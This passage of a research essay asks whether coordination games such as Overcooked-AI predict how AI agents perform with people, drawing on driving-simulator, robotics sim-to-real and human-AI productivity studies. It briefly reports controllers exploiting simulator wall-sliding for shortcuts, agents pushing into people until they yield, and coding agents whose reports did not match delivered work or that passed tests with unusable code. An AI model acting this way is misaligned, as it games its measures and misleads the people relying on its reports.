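People took about a second and a half longer to take back control in the simulator than on the road. At 70 miles per hour, the speed limit on those motorways, a car travels about 46 metres in that time. The simulator therefore lacked absolute validity, as Eriksson acknowledges.

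It is less clear why people were slower. In the simulator, they had to press a button on a touch screen, while in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a lever. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and had used driver-assistance systems before. Eriksson thinks most of the gap comes from the setting itself, because drivers see more risk on a real road and earlier comparisons of simulators and roads found gaps of similar size. That is plausible, but the study can't separate these causes.

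Eriksson does claim relative validity, based on a correlation of 0.97 between drivers' times for taking back control in the simulator and on the road. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two sets of times came from different people and Eriksson sorted each set from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Sorting makes almost any two lists correlate strongly. Suppose three people take 3, 4 and 8 seconds in a simulator, and their matched partners take 6, 2 and 3 seconds on the road. The correlation is −0.45, but it rises above 0.99 when the second list is sorted into 2, 3 and 6.

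The high correlation shows that the two sets of times had a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that simulator times would reveal which drivers are slow or which of two warning systems works better. The medians give some reason for doubt, because taking back control was slower than handing it over in the simulator but slightly faster on the road. The difference on the road is only a tenth of a second, though, and could be chance.

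A better test of relative validity would be whether reading slows drivers by a similar amount in the simulator and in a real car. In the simulator, Eriksson also had people read a magazine while the car drove itself, which raised the median time to take back control from 4.56 to 6.06 seconds. The road drivers didn't have this task, presumably for safety reasons, so the study doesn't include that comparison.

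Some features of ordinary driving are missing from both the simulator and the road test. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), which describes simulator experiments on warnings to take over, suggests that its participants may have reacted faster than drivers would in real life because they knew a takeover was coming. In ordinary use, a car might drive itself for an hour without needing help. The Tesla drivers were also expecting the requests, which came every minute or so. The road test added the danger that the simulator lacked, but not the long, boring stretches of ordinary driving. Real drivers could therefore be slower than people in either of Eriksson's settings.

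The details of an experiment's design can matter as much as whether it uses a simulator. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) tested how well people drive just after taking back control. Seventeen Volvo employees followed another car around a test track at up to about 70 km/h. During the automated parts, they played a game on a tablet while a person in the back seat drove. They then had to take over and steer through a line of cones that imitated roadworks.

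Simulator studies had found that people react late and swerve harder after a period of automation. In Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track study, drivers who had been using automation started steering slightly earlier than in ordinary manual driving, and nobody hit a cone. Their peak accelerations were an estimated 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as in manual driving. Two simulator studies had reported ratios of 1.7 and two to three, although they measured acceleration in different ways.

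The simulator and track studies differed in more than their setting, so the gap between their results doesn't necessarily mean that simulators exaggerate the harm. In the simulator studies, the request to take over came when the hazard appeared. On the track it came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones were visible, so people had time to put down the game and find the pedals. They had also practised with the cones and were driving more slowly than people in the simulator studies typically were. Pipkorn and colleagues say the way to find out how much the setting matters is to run the same procedure in both places.

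They also cite a review of 129 studies in which the average time to take over ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The difference of a second and a half between Eriksson's simulator and the road is small next to that range. Part of the range comes from experimenters' choices, such as how much warning drivers get and whether they are holding something. Overcooked's designers made similar choices about how long soup takes to cook and how long a game lasts, and those numbers could affect which agent wins even if the kitchen looked completely real.

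### A coordination game with real and virtual cars

An experiment can also vary directly what a coordination game leaves out. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, had 120 pairs of people play a driving version of the game of chicken. Two cars start at opposite ends of a single-lane road and each has to reach the other end. A driver who leaves the road to let the other pass slows down by 75%. If reaching the end without slowing is worth $b$ and giving way costs $c$, with $b > c$, the payoffs are:

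| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 (crash) | $b$ |
| You give way | $b - c$ | $b - c$ |

The game lasts ten rounds, so the best fair arrangement is for the drivers to take turns giving way. Each driver then averages $b - c/2$ per round, compared with $b - c$ if both always give way.

Everyone played at home in a web browser, seeing the road through a camera on their car. Half the pairs drove virtual cars. The others steered palm-sized robot cars around a physical model landscape, and knew that the cars were real. Half the pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!", and half had cars that steered out of the way automatically just before a collision. There were 15 pairs for each of the eight combinations. Without automatic steering, these were the shares of rounds that ended in a crash or belonged to a sequence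 of turn-taking:

| | Virtual cars | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, without messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Turn-taking, without messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Turn-taking, with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

Realism reduced crashes whether or not people could send messages, but it made turn-taking more common with messages and rarer without them. Shirado and colleagues found that people with real cars waited longer before giving way, which left the other driver less time to notice and go ahead. They think messages made up for this because people communicated more readily when the other car was real.

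With automatic steering, none of the 60 pairs took turns, whether or not the cars were real and whether or not people could send messages. Crashes also became much rarer. A driver could go straight whatever the other did, because the car would avoid the collision. One participant reported aiming for the largest possible bonus and not being "really concerned about the other driver".

There is strong evidence that automatic steering reduced turn-taking, which made up 15.5% of rounds without it and none with it. The effects of realism are less certain. With messages, the increase from 17.3% to 24.7% is 11 rounds out of 150, and a single pair that took turns throughout would add ten. Without messages, two unusual pairs could account for most of the drop.

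If the pattern is real, improving an abstract game one feature at a time could be misleading. Overcooked-AI has neither physical objects nor messages. Someone who built a physical version without messages might find people cooperating less, and conclude that cooperation in the original game was unrealistically high. Adding messages as well could reverse that conclusion.

The automatic steering shows that the most dangerous omissions are those that change whether partners need to coordinate. It made the cars safer, but it also removed the drivers' reason to coordinate. Suppose agent A takes turns well, while agent B ignores its partner but moves faster. A could easily beat B in a game where collisions are heavily penalized. In a warehouse where every cart automatically steers around people, A's skill would matter little and B could be the better choice. Before relying on a game's ranking,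 a buyer should therefore check whether people and agents at work need each other in the same way as in the game.

Both realism and automatic steering raised the players' earnings, so a researcher who recorded only earnings would have missed that drivers with automatic steering had stopped cooperating.

Unlike in Overcooked, the players' interests in this experiment partly conflict, because each would prefer the other to give way. Both players were also human, and AI only helped them steer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how realism changes people's behaviour towards an AI partner, or whether realism would change the ranking of two agents. The physical cars were also toys, and players who crashed lost only a bonus of at most $1.50.

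### How far the comparison with driving goes

A driving simulator is built to copy one well-defined task. Its designers know what a road looks like and how a car responds to the brake. Researchers can have the same driver take the same bend in the simulator and on a real road, then compare the speeds. When the speeds don't match, they can look for the missing cue and add it.

Overcooked has no obvious real-world counterpart, as driving simulators do in the road. Even if its ranking of agents held in a warehouse, that would be weak evidence that the ranking would hold in a hospital.

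Although a third of studies find that a simulator built to copy real driving isn't valid, an abstract game won't necessarily do worse, because simulators often face a harder test. A validation study may test whether drivers keep the same distance from the kerb as they do on a real road, to within a few centimetres, while a game may only have to show which of two agents is the better partner. If the two agents are nearly equal, however, the game could still rank them wrongly, because the driving studies show that distortions can be large even when researchers have tried hard to avoid them.

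## What robotics shows about simulation and reality

Driving researchers mostly study how leaving things out changes a person's behaviour. A game also leaves out much of what a machine would have to cope with. When an Overcooked agent picks up an onion, it gets the onion every time and within one timestep, whereas a robot's gripper can close in the wrong place or let the onion slip. The fifth premise tolerates such failures as long as they don't change which agent is better. Roboticists have direct evidence on this, because they often test the same controllers in simulation and on a real robot. (A controller, which they usually call a policy, is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements.)

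### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

In robotics, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the real world. Much of it comes from contact, sensing and delay. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that a simulator uses numbers for mass, friction and stiffness to compute what happens when a gripper touches an object, so errors in those numbers change the result. Real cameras add noise and blur, depth sensors can fail on shiny surfaces, and motors respond late.

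The monograph adds two less obvious causes. The robot may meet objects or starting positions that were absent from training. The simulator may also count the wrong thing as success, such as a part that reaches the right depth but wouldn't stay in a real fixture. Overcooked has a version of the second problem, since a soup earns 20 points even if the person had to dodge the agent all the way to the serving area.

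Small errors can also compound by leading the robot into unfamiliar positions, as happened with the Hanabi imitations. If a controller imitates an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in familiar situations, its performance over $T$ steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. In the worst case, doubling the length of a task therefore quadruples the shortfall.

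### Measuring reality or varying the simulator

One standard remedy is to measure the real system and correct the simulator. Let $\xi$ stand for the simulator's settings, such as friction and motor delay, and $D$ for recordings of the real robot. Engineers then look for settings that are probable given the recordings:

$$p(\xi \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \xi)\,p(\xi).$$

Here $p(\xi)$ is how plausible the settings were beforehand, and $p(D \mid \xi)$ is how well a simulator with those settings reproduces the recordings.

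This works only if the simulator includes the mechanism that matters. *Physical AI* gives the example of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. The robots grasp the handle correctly, but the drawer sticks because it has a soft-close damper. The simulated drawer has no damper and opens easily. The engineers have to add one to the simulator before they can measure how strong it should be.

The other remedy, domain randomisation, is to train in many versions of the simulator, so that reality looks like one more variation. If $J(\pi_\theta;\xi)$ is the score of controller $\pi_\theta$ in a world with settings $\xi$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

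$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right],$$

the best average score over settings drawn from a distribution $p$. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube this way, widening the ranges automatically as the hand improved. In ten trials, it solved cubes needing 15 turns six times and the hardest cubes, which need 26, twice. Wider isn't always better, because very broad ranges make a controller overcautious.

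### Partners as another source of variation

Training with many partners follows the same logic. Replace the settings $\xi$ with a partner $h$ from a population $P$, and the aim becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\left[J(\pi_\theta,h)\right].$$

In Fictitious Co-Play, $P$ is the collection of frozen snapshots, and the hope is that a real person will behave like another member of that collection. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of DeepMind's research, calls coordination with unfamiliar partners particularly relevant to robotics and presents the method as a promising step.

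The two methods can also fail in similar ways. Jha and colleagues' agents did much worse after training with a partner that acted at random about half the time. This is somewhat like a robot doing worse after training on an unrealistically wide range of friction.

But engineers can measure friction and put sensible limits on it, while nobody has a list of the habits a stranger might bring to a kitchen. People also adapt to the robot, so a person may behave differently with each controller, whereas the floor is equally slippery for all of them. If $h_\pi$ is how people behave once they are used to controller $\pi$, the score that matters is $J(\pi,h_\pi)$, and we can't learn $h_\pi$ from recordings made before anyone has met the robot.

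As people learn to work around a robot, the ranking of two robots can reverse, even if the simulation was accurate when researchers made it. Suppose a simulation based on people's first day with two warehouse carts correctly predicts that cart A will complete 6 orders an hour and cart B will complete 7. Cart A always takes the same route, so after a week people have learned to keep out of its way and it completes 8. Cart B already adjusts its route around people, which leaves them little to learn, so it stays at 7.

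### Comparing controllers in simulation and reality

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a popular simulator would rank controllers for a wheeled robot in the same order as real-world tests. The robots and controllers are now old, but researchers still use the method. The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three ways and made a 3D scan of each arrangement for the simulator. In each arrangement, nine controllers drove the robot between the same five pairs of points, three times per pair, both in the room and in the simulator. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

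If controller $i$ has an average score of $s_i$ in simulation and $w_i$ in the world, the sim-vs-real correlation across the nine controllers is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(w_i-\bar{w})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (w_i-\bar{w})^2}}.$$

Because it compares machines, not people, it bears directly on choosing an agent.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every controller succeeded almost all the time in the simulator, so their simulated success rates barely differed. For a measure that also penalises detours, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulated scores put 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

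Much of the trouble arose because the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, while the real one stopped. Controllers had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. On the second measure, a controller trained with sliding scored 0.80 in the simulator and 0.58 in the room. Another with the same kind of sensing, but trained without sliding, scored 0.75 in the simulator and 0.66 in the room.

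Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of motor noise. It matched reality best with no sliding and no noise. With those settings, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the other measure, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same real runs to choose the settings and to calculate the final correlations. Turning off sliding was clearly right in any case, since real robots don't slide. It is more surprising that adding motor noise made the predictions worse, since real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues think their model of the noise may have been wrong.

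The controller that performed best in the real room also ranked first in the original simulator, at 0.81, but two others scored 0.80 in the simulator and only about 0.6 in the room. Someone who chose one of those two because it was cheaper to run would have lost much more performance than the 0.01 difference in simulation.

An Overcooked agent could have a similar advantage. In the game, a collision only delays the cooks. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way, but a physical robot that did this would have to stop for safety. An agent that outperforms others by pushing ahead might therefore lose that advantage when it controls a robot arm or a cart.

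### Newer comparisons

Most of the recent comparisons test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In several of them, a simulated copy of a real test ranked the controllers in the same or nearly the same order as the real test. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five controllers on the same 45 arrangements of objects in both settings and found the same order. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned simulator to repeat tests from RoboArena, a public comparison of controllers on real robots. Its ranking of eight controllers had a correlation of 0.97 with the real one.

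Simulated success rates are much less reliable. All five controllers in *SO-101 Bench* did better in simulation than in reality. In *DREAM* (2026), three controllers ranked the same in simulation as in reality on two tasks, but their simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two controllers in nine combinations of scene and task. The better controller also scored higher in simulation in eight of them, even though the simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average. These simulators therefore had relative but not absolute validity.

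With so few controllers, though, even a perfect ranking leaves a lot of uncertainty. A measure called mean maximum rank violation shows how much is at stake. For each controller, take the largest real difference in success between it and any controller that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average over the $n$ controllers:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\; |w_i-w_j|\; v_{ij},$$

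where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator gets the order of $i$ and $j$ wrong and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of four agents in a second workplace, the largest such differences are 10 points for A, 6 for B, 10 for C and none for D, so the measure is 6.5 points. *SO-101 Bench* reports zero, but with a 95% interval that extends to 17 points.

Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with real robots, using five controllers and nine tasks. The researchers varied either the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of instructions or the objects. Rank correlations between simulated and real results averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. The best simulator ranked the same controller first under all four kinds of variation. On real robots,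 that controller came first under three of them and second under the other. Training the controllers a little in this simulator before the test raised its average correlation to 0.88, though the researchers warn that too much training hides how well a controller copes with new situations.

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine robot controllers ranked in simulation and in reality, using results from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. The rank correlation was 0.58 for success and 0.18 for how far the robots got through a task. The controller with the second-highest success rate in reality tied for seventh in simulation. Some of this mismatch is noise, because all but one of the controllers succeeded in fewer than 5% of their real attempts. The simulated and real leaderboards also covered mostly different tasks. On the six tasks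 they shared, the gaps between simulation and reality were largest where a robot had to align things precisely or handle complicated contact, as in hanging up mugs.

| Comparison | Controllers | Same test in both settings? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SO-101 Bench* | 5 | Yes, same object layouts | 1.00 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Yes, same starting conditions | 0.97 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 | Matched tasks | 0.40 to 0.70 |
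| Liu and colleagues | 9 | Mostly different tasks | 0.18 to 0.58 |

The bottom row is the closest to Overcooked, because making onion soup on a grid doesn't replicate any workplace task. An older study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found the same contrast. Results on real robots had a correlation of −0.48 with results on a general simulated benchmark, and 0.90 when the simulation mirrored the real set-up.

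A simulation may not need to copy the real setting exactly if the task is the same. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its own simulated picking tasks with 752 real ones from RoboArena and found a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation for opening and closing things was also positive but less certain.

Some high correlations between simulated and real results are weaker evidence for choosing a controller than they seem. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 for success, but this is across tasks for a single controller, so it measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 after pooling four controllers, three tasks and several levels of difficulty. If every controller fails on the hard tasks in both simulation and reality, a pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the controllers in the wrong order.

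Good simulators don't replace much real testing either, at least for estimating success rates. *Physical AI* describes SureSim, a method that runs a few trials both in simulation and on the robot to estimate the simulator's bias, then uses that estimate to correct the results of many simulated trials. Compared with testing on the robot alone, it reduces the number of real trials needed for about the same precision by only 20 to 25%.

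None of these comparisons included a person as the robot's partner. They show that a ranking can stay the same when a simulator models friction or vision inaccurately, but not that it would if the simulator modeled people inaccurately.

### Table tennis with a changing partner

Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, trained a robot arm to keep a table-tennis rally going with a person for as long as possible. A simulated player would have been useful for training, but nobody could record how people play with the robot until it could play. The researchers got round this in stages:

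1. A person hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. The researchers summarise the hits in 16 numbers, which are the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position, velocity and landing point.
2. The robot learns in simulation to return balls drawn at random from those ranges.
3. It practises with the person on the real table, and the researchers add the person's new hits to the recordings.
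4. The researchers recalculate the ranges and the robot goes back to the simulator, for three rounds of training in all.

Transfer to the real table failed completely until the simulator included the delay in the robot's sensors. The ranges for human play changed a lot after the first round of real play. Some change was inevitable because the first recordings had no robot returning the ball. The ranges changed much less after the second round, although the speed of intermediate players' hits kept changing.

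The researchers compared this method with a simpler one, in which the robot trained once in simulation and then practised on the real table for the same total time. With the refitted model, rallies averaged 22 hits and the longest reached 150. Beginners' rallies were about 70% longer than with the simpler method, and intermediate players' rallies were 175% longer. The simpler method did far better with the one advanced player. Abeyruwan and colleagues suspect that the robot had learned to play fast shots with topspin, which the player returned even faster, but they couldn't fully explain the result. Only five people took part and four of them had co-written the paper, though they rated the controllers without knowing which was which.

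A third kind of controller learned in simulation from a later, refitted model of the player. For beginners and intermediate players, it did about as well as the full method while using only 35% as much real practice. Much of the benefit therefore came from a better model of the player, and people's behaviour had settled enough for such a model to be useful.

Overcooked researchers usually stop at the equivalent of the first stage. Carroll and colleagues trained their human proxy on data from people playing with other people, so it can't show how people play once they know the agent. Refitting the proxy after people have played with each agent would take little effort in a browser game, but different agents might then need different proxies.

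Performance also depended on the human partner. When people played with controllers trained by someone else, the refitted controllers kept about 70% of their performance and the simpler ones about 30%. The controller that the advanced player had trained and preferred lost its lead when other people played with it. In this single case, which controller performed better depended on the partner, although the robot, table and physics stayed the same.

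### Adding weight and friction

*Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds some of the physics that Overcooked leaves out. Two players move objects to a goal area in a simulated two-dimensional world. Heavy objects slow them down, and so does rubbing against a wall. Large objects need two carriers, who have to pull in compatible directions and turn the object to get it through narrow gaps. The benchmark has 12 maps and over 1,000 recordings of pairs of people playing them. In a separate set of 720 recordings, the objects vary in weight, size and shape.

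In a study with 32 people, researchers compared a standard imitation method with their own, called BASS. BASS trains on recombined recordings, so that the same behaviour appears with different partners. During play, it predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the one that would bring the objects closest to the goal. BASS completed more of the task than the standard method both with a copy of itself and with people, so testing without people ranked the two methods correctly.

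One of the standard method's weaknesses still did not show up in self-play. When each agent played with a copy of itself, all the methods were about equally good at pulling in the same direction as their partner, perhaps because both copies tended to choose the same direction. With people, the standard method did worse at this than BASS.

The researchers also counted three common failures:

| Failure | Standard method | BASS |
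|---|---|---|
| Not letting go of an object during a handover | 80% | 34% |
| Not coming to help when needed | 69% | 56% |
| Reaching a large object but failing to grip it | 91% | 48% |

Two of these can hardly happen in Overcooked-AI, where a cook who wants to hand over an onion puts it on the counter in one move. We therefore can't tell from an agent's Overcooked score how often it would fail in these ways. If two agents failed equally often, their ranking might stay the same, but here one failed about twice as often as the other. Nobody seems to have run the same methods in both games to see whether the ranking changes.

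The researchers also found that an agent has to act at least five to ten times a second for people to work with it smoothly. DuoCook omits this requirement by pausing while a language model decides what to do, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. *Moving Out* is still a simulation, and its players don't have to identify objects through a camera or control a robot arm.

### Overcooked agents on real robots

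No published study appears to have put an agent trained in Overcooked on a physical robot. The word "robot" in a paper's title may refer to an on-screen agent. For example, the robot in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* is an on-screen cook. In that paper, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) searched for Overcooked kitchens that bring out different kinds of coordination.

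The closest case is a planner used both in Overcooked-AI and on a real robot arm. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works out which of its partner's moves would still let it reach its own goal. It adapts to whatever the partner is doing and asks for a change only when it would otherwise be stuck. On the robot arm, it took turns with a person to place blocks on a three-by-three grid. In Overcooked-AI, it cooked with a simulated human who had a different recipe. Because the planner computes a new strategy for each task, these results show that a planning method can work in both settings, but not that skill learned in the game carries over. There was also no ranking of several agents to compare between the two settings.

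Using a physical robot doesn't necessarily restore what the game left out. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a person and a robot cook together both in simulation and in a real set-up, and the robot has to work out which of 30 recipes the person has in mind. They take turns doing one action each, and the researchers assume that every step takes the same time whoever does it. The robot never has to get out of the person's way or keep up with them, which are among the main difficulties in Overcooked.

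## What happens when people do real work with AI

Nobody seems to have published a test that ranks the same agents in a coordination game and again in deployment, though a company could have run one privately. Without that direct evidence, we need the five premises to infer performance in deployment from game results.

GPT-4o has come close to being tested both in coordination games and in real work with people, though not by design. It played Overcooked and Hanabi with copies of itself in Agashe and colleagues' tests. It also advised people in the medical trial, served human customers in a tau-bench study and made advertisements with people in an experiment described below. But none of the studies with people included the other models from the games, so the models' rankings in the games can't be compared with their rankings in work with people.

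The next best evidence comes from people doing real or realistic work with AI. It gives some idea of what makes people and AI work well together, and whether a game or a test of the AI alone would have predicted the result.

### Better than people, worse than the best

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, mostly older systems that didn't generate text or images. In 2026, they did the same for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, this time using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data.

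To put different tasks on one scale, they divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation $s$ of individual scores:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}.$$

| Human-AI team compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs to know whether the team does better than the doctor alone, while a company deciding whether to automate a job needs to know whether the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

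The second comparison is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It is also slightly biased against the team. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will make one of them score higher in any given experiment, and the team is then compared with that higher score. This bias can't explain a large loss, but it could add to a small one. Without the outlying experiments, the 2026 figure shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20.

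Separate tests of the AI and the people would have predicted part of this. In the newer data, people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. In the older data, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises them, teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the people were stronger. Teams also tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content. An employer could therefore learn something from testing each separately, but not how much a particular team would lose by working together badly.

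Vaccaro and colleagues also report two patterns relevant to Overcooked, which they treat as exploratory because the experiments differed in many ways at once. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, so two cooks who each look after their own pot may resemble successful human-AI work more than two who keep passing onions. People recruited through crowdwork sites, which supply most of the players in Overcooked studies, benefited less from AI than other participants did.

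More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, so an average of 0.53 is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

The best-known trial of AI in real work comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

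$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI forbidden}} - 1.$$

The programmers had expected $S$ to be −24%, meaning AI would save them about a quarter of their time. Economics experts predicted −39%, and machine learning experts predicted −38%. The result was +19%, meaning the work took longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

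An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues found the opposite effect on an artificial task, in which programmers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster. The two studies used different people and tools, so the kind of task may not fully explain the difference. But someone who had used the web server result to predict how AI would affect experts working on their own code would have got even the direction wrong.

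METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test of AI working alone. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. It passed the programmers' own automatic tests 38% of the time, but when the researchers reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Missing tests and documentation were common problems.

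The automatic score was too high, but even the closer review gave no reason to expect a slowdown. The reviewers estimated that the AI's attempts needed an average of 42 minutes of repairs, while the original programmers had taken about 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. On those figures, starting from the AI's attempt should save almost half the time. The estimates are rough, though, and the reviewers could compare each attempt with a finished human solution. Programmers in the trial had no such solution, and they also had to explain the task, wait, read the result and decide what to trust, which is work that a test of the AI alone leaves out.

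These tools are now old. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

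Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but their answers may be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. March 2025 fell within the original trial, when experienced programmers were slower with AI but thought they were faster. The survey isn't directly comparable with the trial, because it asked about value rather than speed and its respondents had different jobs, but METR also doubts the size of the estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates.

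### Making advertisements with an AI agent

The programmers used AI as a tool, but in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) it worked more like a colleague. Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people recruited online with either another participant or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit the finished advertisement. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where people saw them 4.9 million times.

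People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per person than people in human pairs. A human pair still produced about 30% more in total than one person with an AI, because it had two people working. No one in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, so it can't show whether working with the AI made people more productive than working alone.

On a seven-point scale, other people rated the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher and the pictures 0.14 points lower. On X, the two groups' advertisements had about the same click rates, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −6% to +4%. Each extra point in the text rating was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so a 0.32-point advantage would correspond to an increase of about 1%.

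The raters had also said how likely they were to click, and the two groups didn't differ on that measure. Asking about the outcome directly therefore predicted the field result better than asking people to rate the text. Testing GPT-4o alone might have shown that it was better with words than with pictures, which an Overcooked score probably couldn't have shown, but the experiment didn't include such a test.

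### When success and collaboration come apart

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores whether the job gets done separately from whether the AI follows the requests a person makes along the way, because a team can finish a job even if the AI ignores half of them. It tests agents that operate a computer by typing commands, on 101 tasks such as data analysis and software engineering. Each agent does every task in two ways. In one, it receives complete instructions at the start and works alone. In the other, a simulated user reveals the requirements gradually, corrects the agent, changes some of the requirements and decides whether to authorise risky steps.

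The researchers calculate a success rate $R$ and a collaboration score $S$, then multiply them:

$$J = R \times S.$$

With the agent software Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 58.5% of the tasks alone and 49.5% with the user. Multiplying the second figure by its collaboration score of 17.1% gives a joint score of 8.5%. Liu and colleagues emphasize such drops, but multiplying always produces one unless the collaboration score is perfect. The collaboration score is also harsh, because an agent gets full credit for a type of situation if it handles 75% of cases correctly but none if it handles 74%.

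Their figures can still show whether testing an agent alone predicts how it will do with a user. They ran 11 models, each with three kinds of agent software, which connects a model to the computer and manages its work. Ranking the models by solo success and comparing that ranking with the other two scores gives these rank correlations:

| Agent software | Solo success and success with a user | Solo success and collaboration score |
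|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Codex | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Terminus-2 | 0.79 | −0.05 |

(One model's collaboration score with Codex is inconsistent with its joint score. Using the value that the joint score implies would lower 0.36 to 0.28.)

Solo success was a good predictor of which models would finish the job with a user, but it did not reliably predict which would collaborate well. It predicted the collaboration rankings fairly well with Claude Code but was useless with Terminus-2.

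With Claude Code, the agents passed 98.8% of the checks on following successive changes to requirements, but only 54.4% on remembering earlier constraints and 29.3% on handling conflicting instructions. Some agents also communicated well but delivered work that didn't match what they had said. Among cases where the finished work broke a constraint the user had stated and the communication checks applied, the agent passed all of those checks 53.3% of the time.

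The user in RealCLI is a script, so all of this depends on the third premise, that simulated partners respond as people do. A real person might complain about a broken constraint, or might miss it and pass the work on to someone else.

### Building common ground

Partners who talk to each other build common ground, meaning knowledge that they share and know they share. Psychologists have studied this in pairs of people for decades, so human-AI pairs can be compared with human ones. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle from that research. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and types instructions to a worker, who has to recreate it from a set of 24 similar-looking pieces. The same four pieces return in different arrangements over four rounds, so a pair can save effort by agreeing on names for them.

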